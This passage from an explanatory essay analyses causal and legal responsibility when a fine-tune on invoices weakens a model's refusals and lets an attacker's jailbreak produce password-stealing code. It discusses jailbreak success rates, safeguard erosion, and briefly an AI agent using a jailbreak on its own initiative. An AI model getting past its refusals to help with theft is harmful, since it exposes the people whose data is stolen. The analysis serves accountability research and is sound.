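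Wright answers that the poison could be a cause only if Victoria was alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters to causation but denies that it affects sufficiency. Someone who drinks the poison ends up dead whether or not a bullet arrives first. And if the set of conditions must include Victoria being alive, perhaps it must also include her having no immunity and nobody giving her an antidote, and there is no obvious place to stop adding conditions.

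Fumerton and Kress raise a similar objection with two collapsed bridges. The first blocks a ship's route, and the second, farther up the river, would have blocked it anyway. Wright does not count the second bridge as a cause of the delay because the ship never reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that a ship being below a blockage in the river is sufficient for it not to arrive. By the same reasoning, a determined attacker with access to a capable free model is sufficient for a theft, so the model passes the NESS test even though the attacker never opened it. Wright could require the conditions to be *causally* sufficient, but the definition of a cause would then rely on causation.

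Chance creates a different problem for the NESS test. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that explodes when a radioactive element decays, which happens after five minutes even though the element's half-life is a thousand years. No set of conditions guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, although it passes the but-for test. The same problem arises with an AI model that picks its words partly at random. The fine-tune and the jailbreak together produce a working program 41% of the time, so they are well short of sufficient. If the service recorded the random numbers behind the answer, an investigator could add them to the set of conditions and make it sufficient. This would not solve the problem for the attacker's own decisions. In the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Honoré reports the criticism that human decision-making follows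 no settled patterns, which would greatly limit where the NESS test can be used.

Halpern proposes to fix the problem of unused backups by requiring the set to be "strongly sufficient", which means that it must remain sufficient when the investigator adds any other facts that were true at the time. Once the investigator adds the fact that the free model wrote nothing, having the free model is no longer enough for a theft, so it no longer counts as a cause. The fine-tune and the jailbreak are still enough. The repaired test agrees with the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition on all the examples that Halpern and Pearl used, but it needs a set of equations, so it loses much of the simplicity that made the NESS test attractive.

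### From success rates to one theft

All of this assumed that the original version would have refused. Nobody can observe that directly, because this attack happened only once, on one version. The investigator has to use the rates to estimate how likely a refusal was.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor and the harm both did occur. In other words, it is the probability that the factor was a but-for cause. Imagine 1,000 jailbreak attempts. On the fine-tuned version 410 succeed, and on the original 50 would have. If those 50 are among the 410, the other 360 successes needed the fine-tune:

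(41 − 5) / 41 ≈ 88%

With 200 independent attempts in each cell, the 95% interval is about 77% to 93%. The same calculation for the jailbreak gives (41 − 1) / 41, or about 98%. Like Halpern's degrees of responsibility in the wet forest, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be used as shares of the harm.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible. Doubling the risk gives a 50% probability that the factor caused the harm, which is the threshold for "more probable than not". The fine-tune multiplies the risk by 8.2.

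The 88% figure depends on two assumptions. One is that the change never prevents an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, or "no prevention". This could easily be false. Training on invoices might make the model worse at programming, so that some requests that used to produce a working program now produce one that crashes. If all 50 attempts that would have worked on the original model failed on the fine-tuned version, all 410 successes would be new, and the probability would be 100%. Without the assumption, 88% is only a lower bound, so showing that the fine-tune sometimes blocked attacks would not help the firm.

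The assumption is much less plausible when the comparison is with a different model. Suppose the attacker would otherwise have used a free model that succeeds in 35% of attempts. The formula gives (41 − 35) / 41, or about 15%, but only by assuming that every attempt that works on the free model also works on the fine-tuned assistant. There is little reason to expect that of unrelated models. If success on one were independent of success on the other, the free model would have failed in 65% of the cases where the assistant succeeded, and the two success rates alone are consistent with any share from about 15% to 100%.

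The other assumption is that nothing except the change explains the difference between 5% and 41%. If something else contributes to the difference, statisticians call the problem confounding. Suppose the rates came from the records of two services, one using the fine-tuned version and one using the original. If the fine-tuned service attracted more skilled attackers, who would have succeeded 20% of the time on the original, the probability that the change was a cause would be (41 − 20) / 41, or about 51%. A controlled test of both versions on the same tasks removes this bias, but the real attacker may differ from the simulated one. If the real attacker adapted the jailbreak to each version and so raised the original's rate to 30%, the probability would be only (41 − 30) / 41, or about 27%.

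Confounding can also hide a cause. In an invented lawsuit, Tian and Pearl consider a man who chose to take a drug and died. When researchers assign the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 people die with it and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a 12.5% probability that the drug was necessary for his death. A second study follows 1,000 people who chose the drug, of whom 2 died, and 1,000 who did not, of whom 28 died. Across both groups, 15 in 1,000 people died, one more than the 14 expected from the experiment if nobody had taken the drug. The 2 drug users who died also amount to one in 1,000 across both groups, so they account for the entire excess, and the probability that the drug was necessary for the man's death is 100%. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so those who took it and died would not have died without it. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, but the example shows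 why an investigator should combine a controlled test with records of who attacked the system.

Even if both assumptions hold on average, it is harder to determine what the original would have done because models choose words partly at random. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) covers cases where the outcome stays partly random even after every cause is fixed. Suppose all jailbreak attempts are identical and succeed or fail only by chance. Success on the fine-tuned version is then no evidence about what the original would have done. The original fails 95% of the time, so the probability of necessity is 95% instead of 88%.

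Some requests are easier to get past a model than others, so Watson and Beckers propose replacing "no prevention" with the weaker assumption that the change never lowers the *chance* of success for any kind of attempt. Their formula gives a range of 88% to 99% for the bookkeeping rates. If the compared cases are alike, that range is easier to defend than a single figure for a model that picks its words partly at random.

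### Whether a change that was harmless alone is really a cause

The argument for calling the fine-tune a cause is that, when the theft needed both factors, the passwords would have been safe without it. The fine-tune led to the theft only in combination with the jailbreak, but every cause depends on other conditions. People still call a fatal stabbing a cause of death even though, as Fumerton and Kress observe, a stab to the heart kills only in combination with other conditions, such as the victim being alive at the time and having no hospital nearby.

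The firm's change can be a cause of the harm even if, as the firm may object, it was harmless alone. In the wet forest, the match and the lightning are each harmless alone, and if that disqualified them as causes, the fire would have no cause. The fact that the fine-tune was harmless alone is better evidence about what the firm could have known, which affects blame.

A more promising objection is that the attacker caused the theft and the weakened model was only a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. Halpern notes that whether oxygen counts as a cause depends on how someone models the fire. Most people take oxygen for granted and leave it out, but an investigator of fires on Mount Everest might include it, and then its presence could well be a cause. An investigator of the theft who compares the two versions of the model can't take the fine-tune for granted, because it is the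 difference between them. The fine-tune was also newer than the jailbreak, which was circulating before the firm changed the model. The order of events isn't decisive, though, because the attacker's request came after the fine-tune.

The broadest objection is that countless trivial conditions count as causes under these tests. Fumerton and Kress describe a railway worker who fails to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. The collision also would not have happened if Bill Gates had been carefully monitoring the worker. By that standard, the theft had thousands of causes, including the invention of the computer and every passing stranger's failure to look at the attacker's screen.

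They reply that a factual test is only one of several limits. It excludes a great many acts that made no contribution, and the law then considers only wrongful conduct and adds further limits on liability. In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Honoré describes another limit, a theory long orthodox in German civil law under which something is a cause only if it substantially raised the probability of the harm. Suppose someone wrongfully delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes. Under this theory, the delay did not cause the death, because it did not make a crash much more likely. The invoice fine-tune easily meets the probability condition.

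These replies are enough to justify calling the fine-tune *a* cause of a theft that needed it. They don't justify calling it *the* cause.

### Choosing "the cause" from among the conditions

People usually pick out the unusual condition as the cause. In an example from Halpern, a man leaves work at 5:30 as he always does, meets unusually bad traffic, and arrives home ten minutes late. He would have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people name the traffic as the cause. Honoré adds that a deliberate act intended to cause the harm also stands out, so the attacker's choice needs separate treatment.

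Halpern turns the preference for the unusual into a formal rule. He ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and counts a factor as a cause only if the alternative that shows its effect is at least as normal as what actually happened. In his example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient named Billy forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated Billy too, so without the rule all 100 failures would be causes of his continued illness. With the rule, only the assigned doctor's failure is a cause, because it is more normal for the assigned doctor to treat Billy than for nobody to do so, and less normal for an unassigned doctor to step in.

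The rule also excludes many of the trivial conditions. It would be less normal for Bill Gates to monitor a railway worker than not to, so his failure to do so is not a cause of the collision. The invoice fine-tune remains a cause because it is normal for a bookkeeping service to run the original version of a model.

It is harder to decide whether the missing joint test was a cause. The original developer, the firm and the bookkeeping service could each have tried the jailbreak on the fine-tuned version. If a contract made this the firm's job, the firm is like the assigned doctor. If nobody had the job, the answer depends on whether "normal" means what people usually do or what they ought to do. Hospital doctors mostly do what they ought to, but people who fine-tune models may not. If most well-intentioned developers are unaware of the danger, as Fraser and colleagues thought probable, skipping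 the test may be both common and careless. An investigator would then treat the omission as background if the standard is common practice, but as a cause if it is competent practice.

People have long disputed whether this choice is a finding of fact. Fumerton and Kress imagine one person carelessly leaving a log in the road and another driving too fast to stop in time. People could agree on every physical detail of the crash and still disagree about which person caused it, probably because they disagree about who was responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American legal scholar Henry Edgerton found a similar pattern in court decisions in the 1920s. When two fires merged and destroyed a house, and either would have been enough, courts treated a careless person's fire as a cause if the other fire was also someone's fault, but not if the other fire was natural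 or innocently started. The careless person's fire did the same thing in both situations, so Edgerton concluded that the courts were deciding on policy grounds.

Honoré describes a dispute over the ordinary criteria for causation, abnormality and deliberate action. Defenders say the criteria come from common sense and keep causation a question of fact. Critics say they are too vague to settle hard cases, so applying them amounts to deciding who should pay. They add that a condition can be the best explanation of a harm without being the best basis for liability.

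Fumerton and Kress take a middle position that suits the bookkeeping case. They argue that whether something contributed to a harm can be a purely factual question, even if singling out one contributor is not. Whether the original version would have refused the attacker's text is factual, although the answer may only be a probability. Calling the jailbreak "the cause" and the fine-tune a mere condition also requires a judgment about what people who modify models normally do or ought to do, and an investigator who makes that judgment should state the standard they used.

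## Whether the attacker's choice relieves those who changed the model

The firm in the bookkeeping example wanted to sort invoices. The attacker found a jailbreak and used it to steal passwords. Many people would hold the attacker alone responsible for the theft, even if it would have failed on the original version of the model.

This reaction matches a doctrine in the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries. Under the doctrine, a later act or event, called a superseding cause, can relieve an earlier contributor of liability. A court can then accept that the fine-tune was a but-for cause of the theft and still decide that the firm is not liable for it.

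### Free and deliberate wrongs

Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, gave the classic statement of the idea. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) quotes their formula, under which a later act cuts the causal connection if it is "free, deliberate and informed" and "intended to exploit the situation created by the defendant". A waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink acts freely but is not informed, so the poisoner stays responsible. An attacker who pastes in a jailbreak to get a password-stealing program meets every condition.

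The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer list of conditions for British and American law. The later person must act after the defendant, contribute significantly to the harm, and usually intend it, although recklessness (but not mere carelessness) is sometimes enough. The person must also act without coercion, have a motive that the defendant did not supply, and be a responsible agent, which rules out young children and people who are insane or very drunk. If the firm had paid the attacker, the motive condition would fail. The list describes human actors, so if an AI agent found and used the jailbreak on its own initiative, a court would presumably have to look for a responsible person behind it.

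In a 1910 Kentucky case, the defendant had carelessly spilled gasoline, and a man lit a cigar and threw the match on the ground. The court held that if he threw it carelessly, both parties had caused the fire, but if he meant to start a fire, his act superseded the spill as the cause. His intention mattered even though the gasoline would burn the same way in either case. Courts have made the same distinction when someone leaves a ditch uncovered and another person pushes a passerby into it.

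Many scholars doubt that this distinction has anything to do with causation. Abrams reports that the legal philosopher Michael Moore calls the underlying picture "stone age metaphysics" because it treats human choices as if nothing had caused them. John Gardner, another legal philosopher, raises a simpler objection in his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Suppose a man is stabbed, and the ambulance carrying him falls into a river when a bridge collapses. Any explanation of his drowning has to include the collapse, but it is hard to see why it should then leave out the stabbing, which put him in the ambulance.

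Abrams defends the rule without assuming that choices are uncaused. He proposes starting from the harm, tracing backward through its causes, and stopping at the first person who can bear the whole responsibility. To check the result, he imagines that the person who dug the ditch has paid the victim and now sues the person who did the pushing. Someone who pushed by accident could reply that the ditch made the push far more harmful, but someone who pushed on purpose could not use that defense. Similarly, if the firm sued the attacker, the attacker could not defend himself by saying that the firm's fine-tune made the jailbreak work better.

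This is a good argument about whether the firm or the attacker should bear the final cost. It is less convincing as a reason to reject the victim's claim against the firm, because the victim may never find the attacker, or the attacker may have no money.

### When the later wrong is the very risk

The main exception applies when the earlier party was careless precisely because someone might commit the later wrong. In *Hines v. Garrett*, decided in Virginia in 1921, a railroad carried a young woman past her stop and left her to walk back at night through an area known to be dangerous. Two men raped her. The court held the railroad liable despite their crimes, because exposing her to that kind of attack was what made it careless. In an earlier Georgia case, a railroad also carried a passenger past her stop, but she spent the night in a hotel and was injured in a fire there. That railroad was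 not liable. Its mistake had led to her being in the hotel, but staying there exposed her to no unusual danger.

The exception matters for AI models because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests partly to prevent deliberate misuse. If a modifier carelessly weakens those refusals, the risk of such misuse is what makes its conduct careless. A modifier with a duty to keep a safeguard working can't avoid responsibility just because the person who got past it was a criminal, in the same way that a hotel that left its safe unlocked can't avoid responsibility by blaming the burglar.

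The exception doesn't establish that the modifier had such a duty, though. The bookkeeping service may have relied on the firm to preserve the model's refusals, or it may have bought a tool for sorting invoices and itself taken responsibility for security. Much of the argument about "breaking the chain" is about whether the modifier had this duty in the first place.

The law on removing protection is a partial guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "double prevention", such as when someone stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. Courts often treat that person as a cause of the drowning. But they treat some cases of double prevention as merely allowing harm, and then impose liability only in special circumstances, such as when the defendant had undertaken to help or had created the danger. Training away refusals that the original developer built in looks like holding back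 the lifeguard. A service that switches off an extra filter it had provided voluntarily is more like a volunteer lifeguard going home. It therefore has a better claim that it only allowed the theft, unless customers had come to rely on the filter.

Even where the exception applies, Abrams thinks the attacker should be primarily liable. In his view, a party that failed in a duty to protect owes the victim compensation but can recover all of it from the deliberate wrongdoer, if that person is caught. This seems sensible in the bookkeeping case, because the victim gets paid and the attacker gains nothing from the firm's mistake.

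### Foreseeability

Another view is that a separate rule about deliberate wrongs is unnecessary, because a careless party should answer for the harms it ought to have foreseen, whoever causes them. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarize American case law, has moved toward this view. Its Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The drafters said they kept a section on intervening acts only because of the doctrine's long history.

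*Maynard v. Snapchat* shows the two views in conflict. Snapchat, a photo-sharing app, had a filter that displayed the user's speed. A driver using it at 107 miles per hour hit another car and severely injured a man, who sued the company. Snapchat's terms forbade illegal use, and a pop-up told users not to use the app while driving. The trial court ruled that the driver's conduct had broken the causal chain. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable risk of some harm from the design, and sent the case back. A dissenting judge thought the court should have given some weight to the fact that the speeding was a crime.

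Terms of use that forbid hacking would therefore not alone protect a careless modifier in a court that took this approach. However, the case is only a partial guide because the driver wanted to post a high speed and did not intend to hit anyone, while the attacker in the bookkeeping example intended the theft.

Foreseeability is also an imperfect test, because almost anything is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. Courts have called it foreseeable that a pedestrian knocked unconscious by one car will be run over by a second. According to the standard American treatise on torts, the word has in such cases "traveled a long way from its original meaning". Anyone who modifies a model can foresee that somebody will try to misuse it, but nobody could foresee without testing that a fine-tune on invoices would raise one jailbreak's success rate from 5% to 41%. An investigator needs a description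 between these two, and a useful one is the most specific risk that a competent modifier would have known how to look for.

Gardner adds that people bear more risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they only give them an opportunity to do. This distinction helps the firm, because the fine-tune gave the attacker only an opportunity, and the wish to steal passwords came from elsewhere. Snapchat's filter, by contrast, arguably gave drivers a reason to speed. But an opportunity can be enough when the earlier party was supposed to be keeping watch. In the English case *Dorset Yacht*, a government department took young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalized some yachts. The court held the department responsible because the vandalism was fairly predictable.

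### Control over the relevant choice

Writers who base responsibility on control disagree about what kind of control matters. In an 1888 judgment, Oliver Wendell Holmes described a tendency to look no further back than the last wrongdoer, especially one with "complete and intelligent control of the consequences" of the earlier wrong. That standard suggests holding the attacker responsible, since the attacker decided whether to commit the theft.

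Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, considers every opportunity to prevent the harm, though he says control isn't all that matters. In his view, the Drupal project is not responsible when someone uses its code to run a fraudulent website, because the owner controls what the site does. But the project controls how it handles reports of security flaws. Its security team keeps a report private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. He also mentions that many American states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bartender is still responsible for continuing to serve the customer, even if the customer then chose to drive.

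Buytaert's version suits AI models better, since several parties may each have been able to stop the misuse. But it sets no standard for how well each party had to use its control, so an investigator still needs foreseeability, or something similar, to judge their conduct.

### Four modifiers

Suppose that four firms each produced a version on which the jailbreak succeeds 41% of the time, and the same attacker used each version to steal passwords. One firm removed the refusals on purpose. To keep the jailbreak necessary in its case, assume that the bookkeeping service's own filter still stops plain harmful requests. Unless a statute settles the matter, the views give these answers:

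| The modifier | Deliberate wrong ends responsibility | Foreseeability | Control over prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed refusals on purpose | Relieved, unless it meant to help with misuse | Responsible | Responsible |
| Weakened refusals unknowingly | Relieved | Responsible if a competent modifier would have found the weakness | Responsible for how it trained and tested |
| Knew of the jailbreak from a warning | Relieved | Responsible | Responsible if it could still act |
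| Could not have known of the jailbreak | Relieved | Usually relieved | Relieved until it learns of the jailbreak |

The column on deliberate wrongs states the rule but omits its exception. That exception would reverse the answer for any firm that was careless with a safeguard it had a duty to keep.

A firm may deliberately remove a model's refusals without intending a theft, for example because the original model kept refusing harmless questions about fraud in company accounts. Taken literally, Hart and Honoré's formula relieves this firm of responsibility as long as it didn't want anyone to steal, even if it knew exactly what it had removed. That result is hard to accept, and it is the best reason not to apply the formula without the exception.

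The firm's purpose can change the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an old legal maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. If the firm removed the refusals so that this attacker could steal passwords, the attacker's free choice is no defense, and criminal law could treat the firm as an accomplice. Who can access the model also matters. A researcher who removes refusals on an isolated computer has exposed nobody to harm, and if a burglar steals the copy, the researcher's responsibility depends on whether they stored it carelessly.

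The responsibility of the firm that unknowingly weakened refusals depends almost entirely on whether it should have tried a jailbreak on the fine-tuned version. The jailbreak was already circulating online, and a few hundred attempts would have revealed the problem. The case against the firm is stronger if the original developer's documentation warned that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, or if the firm knew that strangers could type anything into the assistant. It is stronger still if the firm told the service that its version was as safe as the original, since the service may then have skipped its own tests. If the firm had built the model for two accountants in a locked office and the service put it online without asking, most of the responsibility would fall on the service.

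A firm that was warned could foresee the attack, but how much it could foresee depends on the warning. It learns very little from being told that "jailbreaks exist", but it has no excuse for carrying on unchanged after being told that "this text works on your version two times in five". Timing also matters because it affects what the firm could still control. If the warning came before release, the firm could have retrained the model or held it back. If it came after people had downloaded the weights, the firm couldn't recall every copy, but it could still have told the bookkeeping service, much as the Drupal team tells site owners to upgrade.

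Suppose the firm did warn the service, and the service ignored the warning. Courts have disagreed about similar cases involving parents. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) describes *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case in which a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court decided that the seller was not the cause because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, decided in New York in 1928, a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. His mother hid it, he found it six months later, and a shot blinded a younger child in one eye. The court held the seller liable. A firm that clearly warns the service while there is still time to act has a better defense than either seller, because neither seller had tried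 to undo the danger.

Suppose the attacker used a jailbreak that nobody had thought of when the firm released its version. All of the views favor this firm, but only to a degree, because it could have been unaware of this attack and still careless about attacks in general. Courts often hold that a defendant who could foresee the harm can be liable without having foreseen how it would happen. For example, someone who leaves explosive residue in an oil tank can be liable when lightning sets it off. If known jailbreaks would have exposed the same weakness, the novelty of this one does little to excuse the firm. If the firm tested its version thoroughly with known attacks and found no increase in risk, it did all that anyone could ask. Once it learns of the new jailbreak, it is in the same position as the firm that had a warning.

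### Experiments on shared causes

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people reason as courts did in *Carter v. Towne*. Earlier studies had found that people rate the first person in a chain of events as less of a cause when the next person acts voluntarily. Kominsky and colleagues asked instead whether one person's *wrongdoing* reduces the causal role that people assign to someone else. They asked online participants to rate statements such as "Suzy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

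In the first experiment, 60 people read about a couple who end up with a matching pair of bookends. Sue buys one, and Bill either buys the other or steals it from a friend. When Bill stole his, agreement that he caused them to have the pair rose from 4.80 to 5.97, and agreement that Sue caused it fell from 4.40 to 3.37, although she did the same thing in both versions. Bill's theft came before Sue's purchase, so the effect doesn't require the wrongful act to come last.

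The third experiment is the most relevant to attribution because it varied whether the outcome needed both people or only one. Suzy and Billy both enter a room at 9 a.m., and Billy either has permission or has been told to stay away. When it took two people to set off the motion detector, Suzy's rating was 4.11 if Billy had permission and 2.46 if he didn't. When one person was enough, there was no real difference between her ratings, which were 4.62 and 4.53 respectively. People discount the innocent party's role when both factors are needed, as in Halpern's wet forest, but not when one is enough, as in the dry forest. The invoice firm's case is like the wet forest because the harm needed both the firm's change and the attacker's actions.

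Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a formula for these judgments. Let P(C) stand for how normal the factor under judgment is, from 0 to 1, and P(A) for how normal the other factor is. People imagine alternatives to what happened, and normal alternatives come to mind more readily. When they imagine the factor missing, they check whether the outcome needed it. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been enough. If the outcome needs both factors, the answer to the first check is always yes, and the answer to the second is yes only when the other factor is also present. The strength of C as a cause is then:

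(1 − P(C)) × 1 + P(C) × P(A)

Suppose, using invented values, that an ordinary fine-tune has a normality of 0.9 and a criminal's jailbreak has a normality of 0.1. The fine-tune scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the jailbreak scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If the second factor were as ordinary as the fine-tune, the fine-tune would score 0.91. A firm's deliberate removal of refusals, also with a normality of 0.1, would score 0.91 even alongside the criminal's jailbreak. The formula therefore predicts that people will largely excuse the ordinary fine-tuner but not the firm that removed refusals on purpose.

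It makes a stranger prediction for cases where either factor is enough. There the strength of C is P(C), so a wrongful act should seem *less* of a cause than a proper one. Icard and colleagues tested this with four stories and 426 people. When the outcome needed both people, agreement that Billy had caused it rose from 3.37 to 5.61 if he broke a rule. When one person was enough, agreement fell from 4.18 to 3.25 if he broke a rule. A further experiment with 370 people replaced broken rules with unlikely events and found the same reversal. Ratings rose from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were needed and fell from 4.67 to 3.89 when either was enough.

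Scholars in experimental jurisprudence, which uses experiments to study legal concepts, have compared these patterns with court decisions on proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to support liability. Many decisions fit the patterns, in that a deliberate crime usually supersedes an earlier careless act but a second careless act usually doesn't. The scholars conclude that judges follow an ordinary concept of causation that already contains some moral judgment. On this account, people first judge whether an act was wrong, use that to decide what caused the harm, and then decide who should be liable. Edgerton, who studied the cases of merging fires, had instead concluded that courts were deciding on policy grounds.

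### A bias or a sound rule

One explanation of the experiments is that people want to blame the wrongdoer and excuse everyone else, so they adjust their causal judgments to match. Kominsky and colleagues accept that such motives exist but show that they can't explain the whole effect. In another experiment, two employees, Suzy and Billy, opened a central computer at the same moment and accidentally deleted emails carrying dangerous viruses. The result was good, so nobody needed excusing, yet Suzy's causal rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy had broken a rule. The effect also appeared in a game that a player won by combining a coin flip with a dice roll. Although people don't blame dice, the coin flip's rating fell from 5.19 to 2.88 when the roll was very unlikely. A simple urge to blame also probably wouldn't explain why the effect disappeared when one person was enough to trigger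 the detector.

Some bias may remain. Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule raised a person's causal rating less in the one story with a good outcome than in the others. They suggest that people may be reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results.

Even if the pattern is part of normal causal thinking, an investigator shouldn't necessarily follow it. The reversal is a clear reason for caution. If the attacker had run working programs from two models at once, and either would have been enough, people following the pattern would see a firm that deliberately removed refusals as less of a cause than one that weakened them by accident, but no sensible rule of responsibility would favor the firm that acted deliberately.

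The pattern is easier to defend when the harm needs both factors. Scholars in experimental jurisprudence suggest that normality indicates which possibilities a reasonable person should plan for. A driver should leave room in case the car ahead brakes suddenly, but needn't bulletproof their own car in case the passengers ahead start shooting. By the same reasoning, a firm that makes a tool for two trusted accountants needn't plan for one of them being a determined criminal.

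That reasoning fails when someone's task is to guard against wrongdoing, and the courts' exception reflects this. The same scholars acknowledge that cases like *Hines* don't fit the pattern. They suggest that people who have a protective duty in mind will readily imagine the crime it is meant to prevent, and so will stop excusing the person who neglected it. They proposed this without experimental evidence. It would be easy to test with the bookkeeping example, by telling only half the participants that the firm had promised to keep the model's refusals working.

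There is reason to expect people to be too lenient toward careless modifiers. Precautions should depend largely on how often attacks happen, but people judging who caused a harm seem to give more weight to whether an act was forbidden than to how common it was. Icard and colleagues describe an earlier study about an office where professors always took pens, against the rules, and administrative assistants never did, although they were allowed to. When a professor and an assistant each took a pen and the pens ran out, most participants said the professor had caused the problem, even though the assistant's act was the rare one. People may likewise treat a jailbreak as an extraordinary event that excuses everyone else, even when attackers try jailbreaks on every public assistant. An investigator can guard against this by deciding what a competent modifier would have tested, and whether this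 one tested it, before considering how badly the attacker behaved.

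## Dividing the harm among contributors

Suppose the attacker makes 1,000 attempts with the jailbreak on the fine-tuned bookkeeping assistant, and each working program leads to one theft that costs a customer $1,000. At the rates in the example, 410 attempts produce a working program, so the customers lose $410,000. Of the 410 thefts, 360 (88%) needed the fine-tune and 400 (98%) needed the jailbreak. If the firm and the attacker each paid for the thefts that needed their contribution, they would pay a total of $760,000 for a loss of $410,000.

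### Why the percentages exceed 100

The arithmetic is sound, and epidemiologists often get totals like this. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains them with a model in which a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. The paper draws the set as a pie, and a pie with a missing slice does not produce the disease. The idea is close to the NESS test, but epidemiologists use it to count cases.

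The 410 thefts fall into three groups. Ten would have happened without either factor, 40 needed the jailbreak but not the fine-tune, and 360 needed both. Removing either factor would have prevented all 360, so they count toward both percentages.

Rothman and Greenland give an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%). The sum of such percentages has no upper limit, since if a harm needs ten factors, each accounts for 100% of it.

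The firm therefore can't argue that the jailbreak accounts for 98% of the thefts and leaves at most 2% for the fine-tune. Scientists made the same mistake in the 1970s when they criticized an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health that attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. They added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left.

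The factor that looks like the cause can depend on which one the observer varies. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl that develops yellow shanks if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and gives some birds white corn, blames the diet. Likewise, an engineer who tries one jailbreak on fifty models will tend to blame the model, and one who tries fifty jailbreaks on one model will tend to blame the jailbreak.

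Success rates alone don't usually show how many cases belong in each group. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) imagine two people and two exposures. Either exposure would make the first person ill, but the second falls ill only with both. Each exposure alone therefore produces one case and the two together produce two, so the effects add up even though one case needed both. The bookkeeping example avoids this problem if neither factor ever blocks an attack, because the fine-tune adds no successes by itself and so there can be no attempts for which either factor would have been enough.

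Totals can also be wrong when the shares come from mismatched comparisons. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that nobody has together, so no case can be counted twice. Even so, a standard formula gives 16.7% for one exposure and 37.5% for the other, which add up to more than the joint figure of about 44%. This happens because each calculation treats everyone without that exposure as having only the background risk, although some of them have the other exposure. The original developer would make the same error if it divided the jailbreak's 4 points by the 5% rate on its own version and added the resulting 80% to the firm's 88%.

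### The Shapley value

The percentages above are the right ones for comparing remedies, and they don't have to add up to 100 for that purpose. When splitting a bill, however, the shares must total 100%, so somebody must decide how to divide the 360 thefts that needed both factors.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. Add the contributors one at a time, record how much each raises the total when it joins, and average over every possible order. In the example, the total is the 40 points by which the two factors raise the success rate above its starting level of 1%:

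| Order | Added by the fine-tune | Added by the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune first | 0 | 40 |
| Jailbreak first | 36 | 4 |
| Average | 18 | 22 |

The firm's share of the bill is $180,000 and the jailbreak's is $220,000. The other $10,000 comes from thefts the attacker would have committed anyway with plain requests, so neither factor caused them. With two factors, the Shapley value gives each one its separate effect plus half of the interaction contrast, which is 36 here.

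The attraction of the method is that it follows from a few general rules, or axioms. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, list five that their version satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to exactly the amount to divide.
- **Symmetry:** contributors that make identical contributions get equal shares.
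- **Null player:** a contributor that never changes the total gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the harm consists of two parts, each contributor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.
- **Monotonicity:** a contributor's share doesn't fall when its influence grows.

The first four are enough to produce the figures above. Additivity lets us split the 40 points into 4 that need only the jailbreak and 36 that need both factors. The fine-tune is a null player for the 4 points, so the jailbreak gets all of them. The factors are interchangeable for the 36 points, since removing either one eliminates all 36, so symmetry and efficiency give each factor 18.

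Additivity is hard to dispute when the harm is a count of thefts. The null-player rule is reasonable for compensation, though a regulator might want to penalize a firm that skipped every test and happened to do no damage. The fine-tune was harmless alone, but it is not a null player because it adds 36 points when the jailbreak is present.

Efficiency is more doubtful because it requires dividing all of the harm among the listed contributors, even though the original developer accepted a 5% success rate and the bookkeeping service put the assistant online.

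Symmetry is the easiest of these rules to dispute, because it gives a careless firm and a thief equal shares if they have the same effect on the success rate. A weighted version of the Shapley value drops this rule. If the attacker's weight is nine times the firm's, the firm gets 3.6 of the 36 joint points and the attacker gets 32.4. The weights have to come from a judgment about conduct, because they can't be calculated from the success rates.

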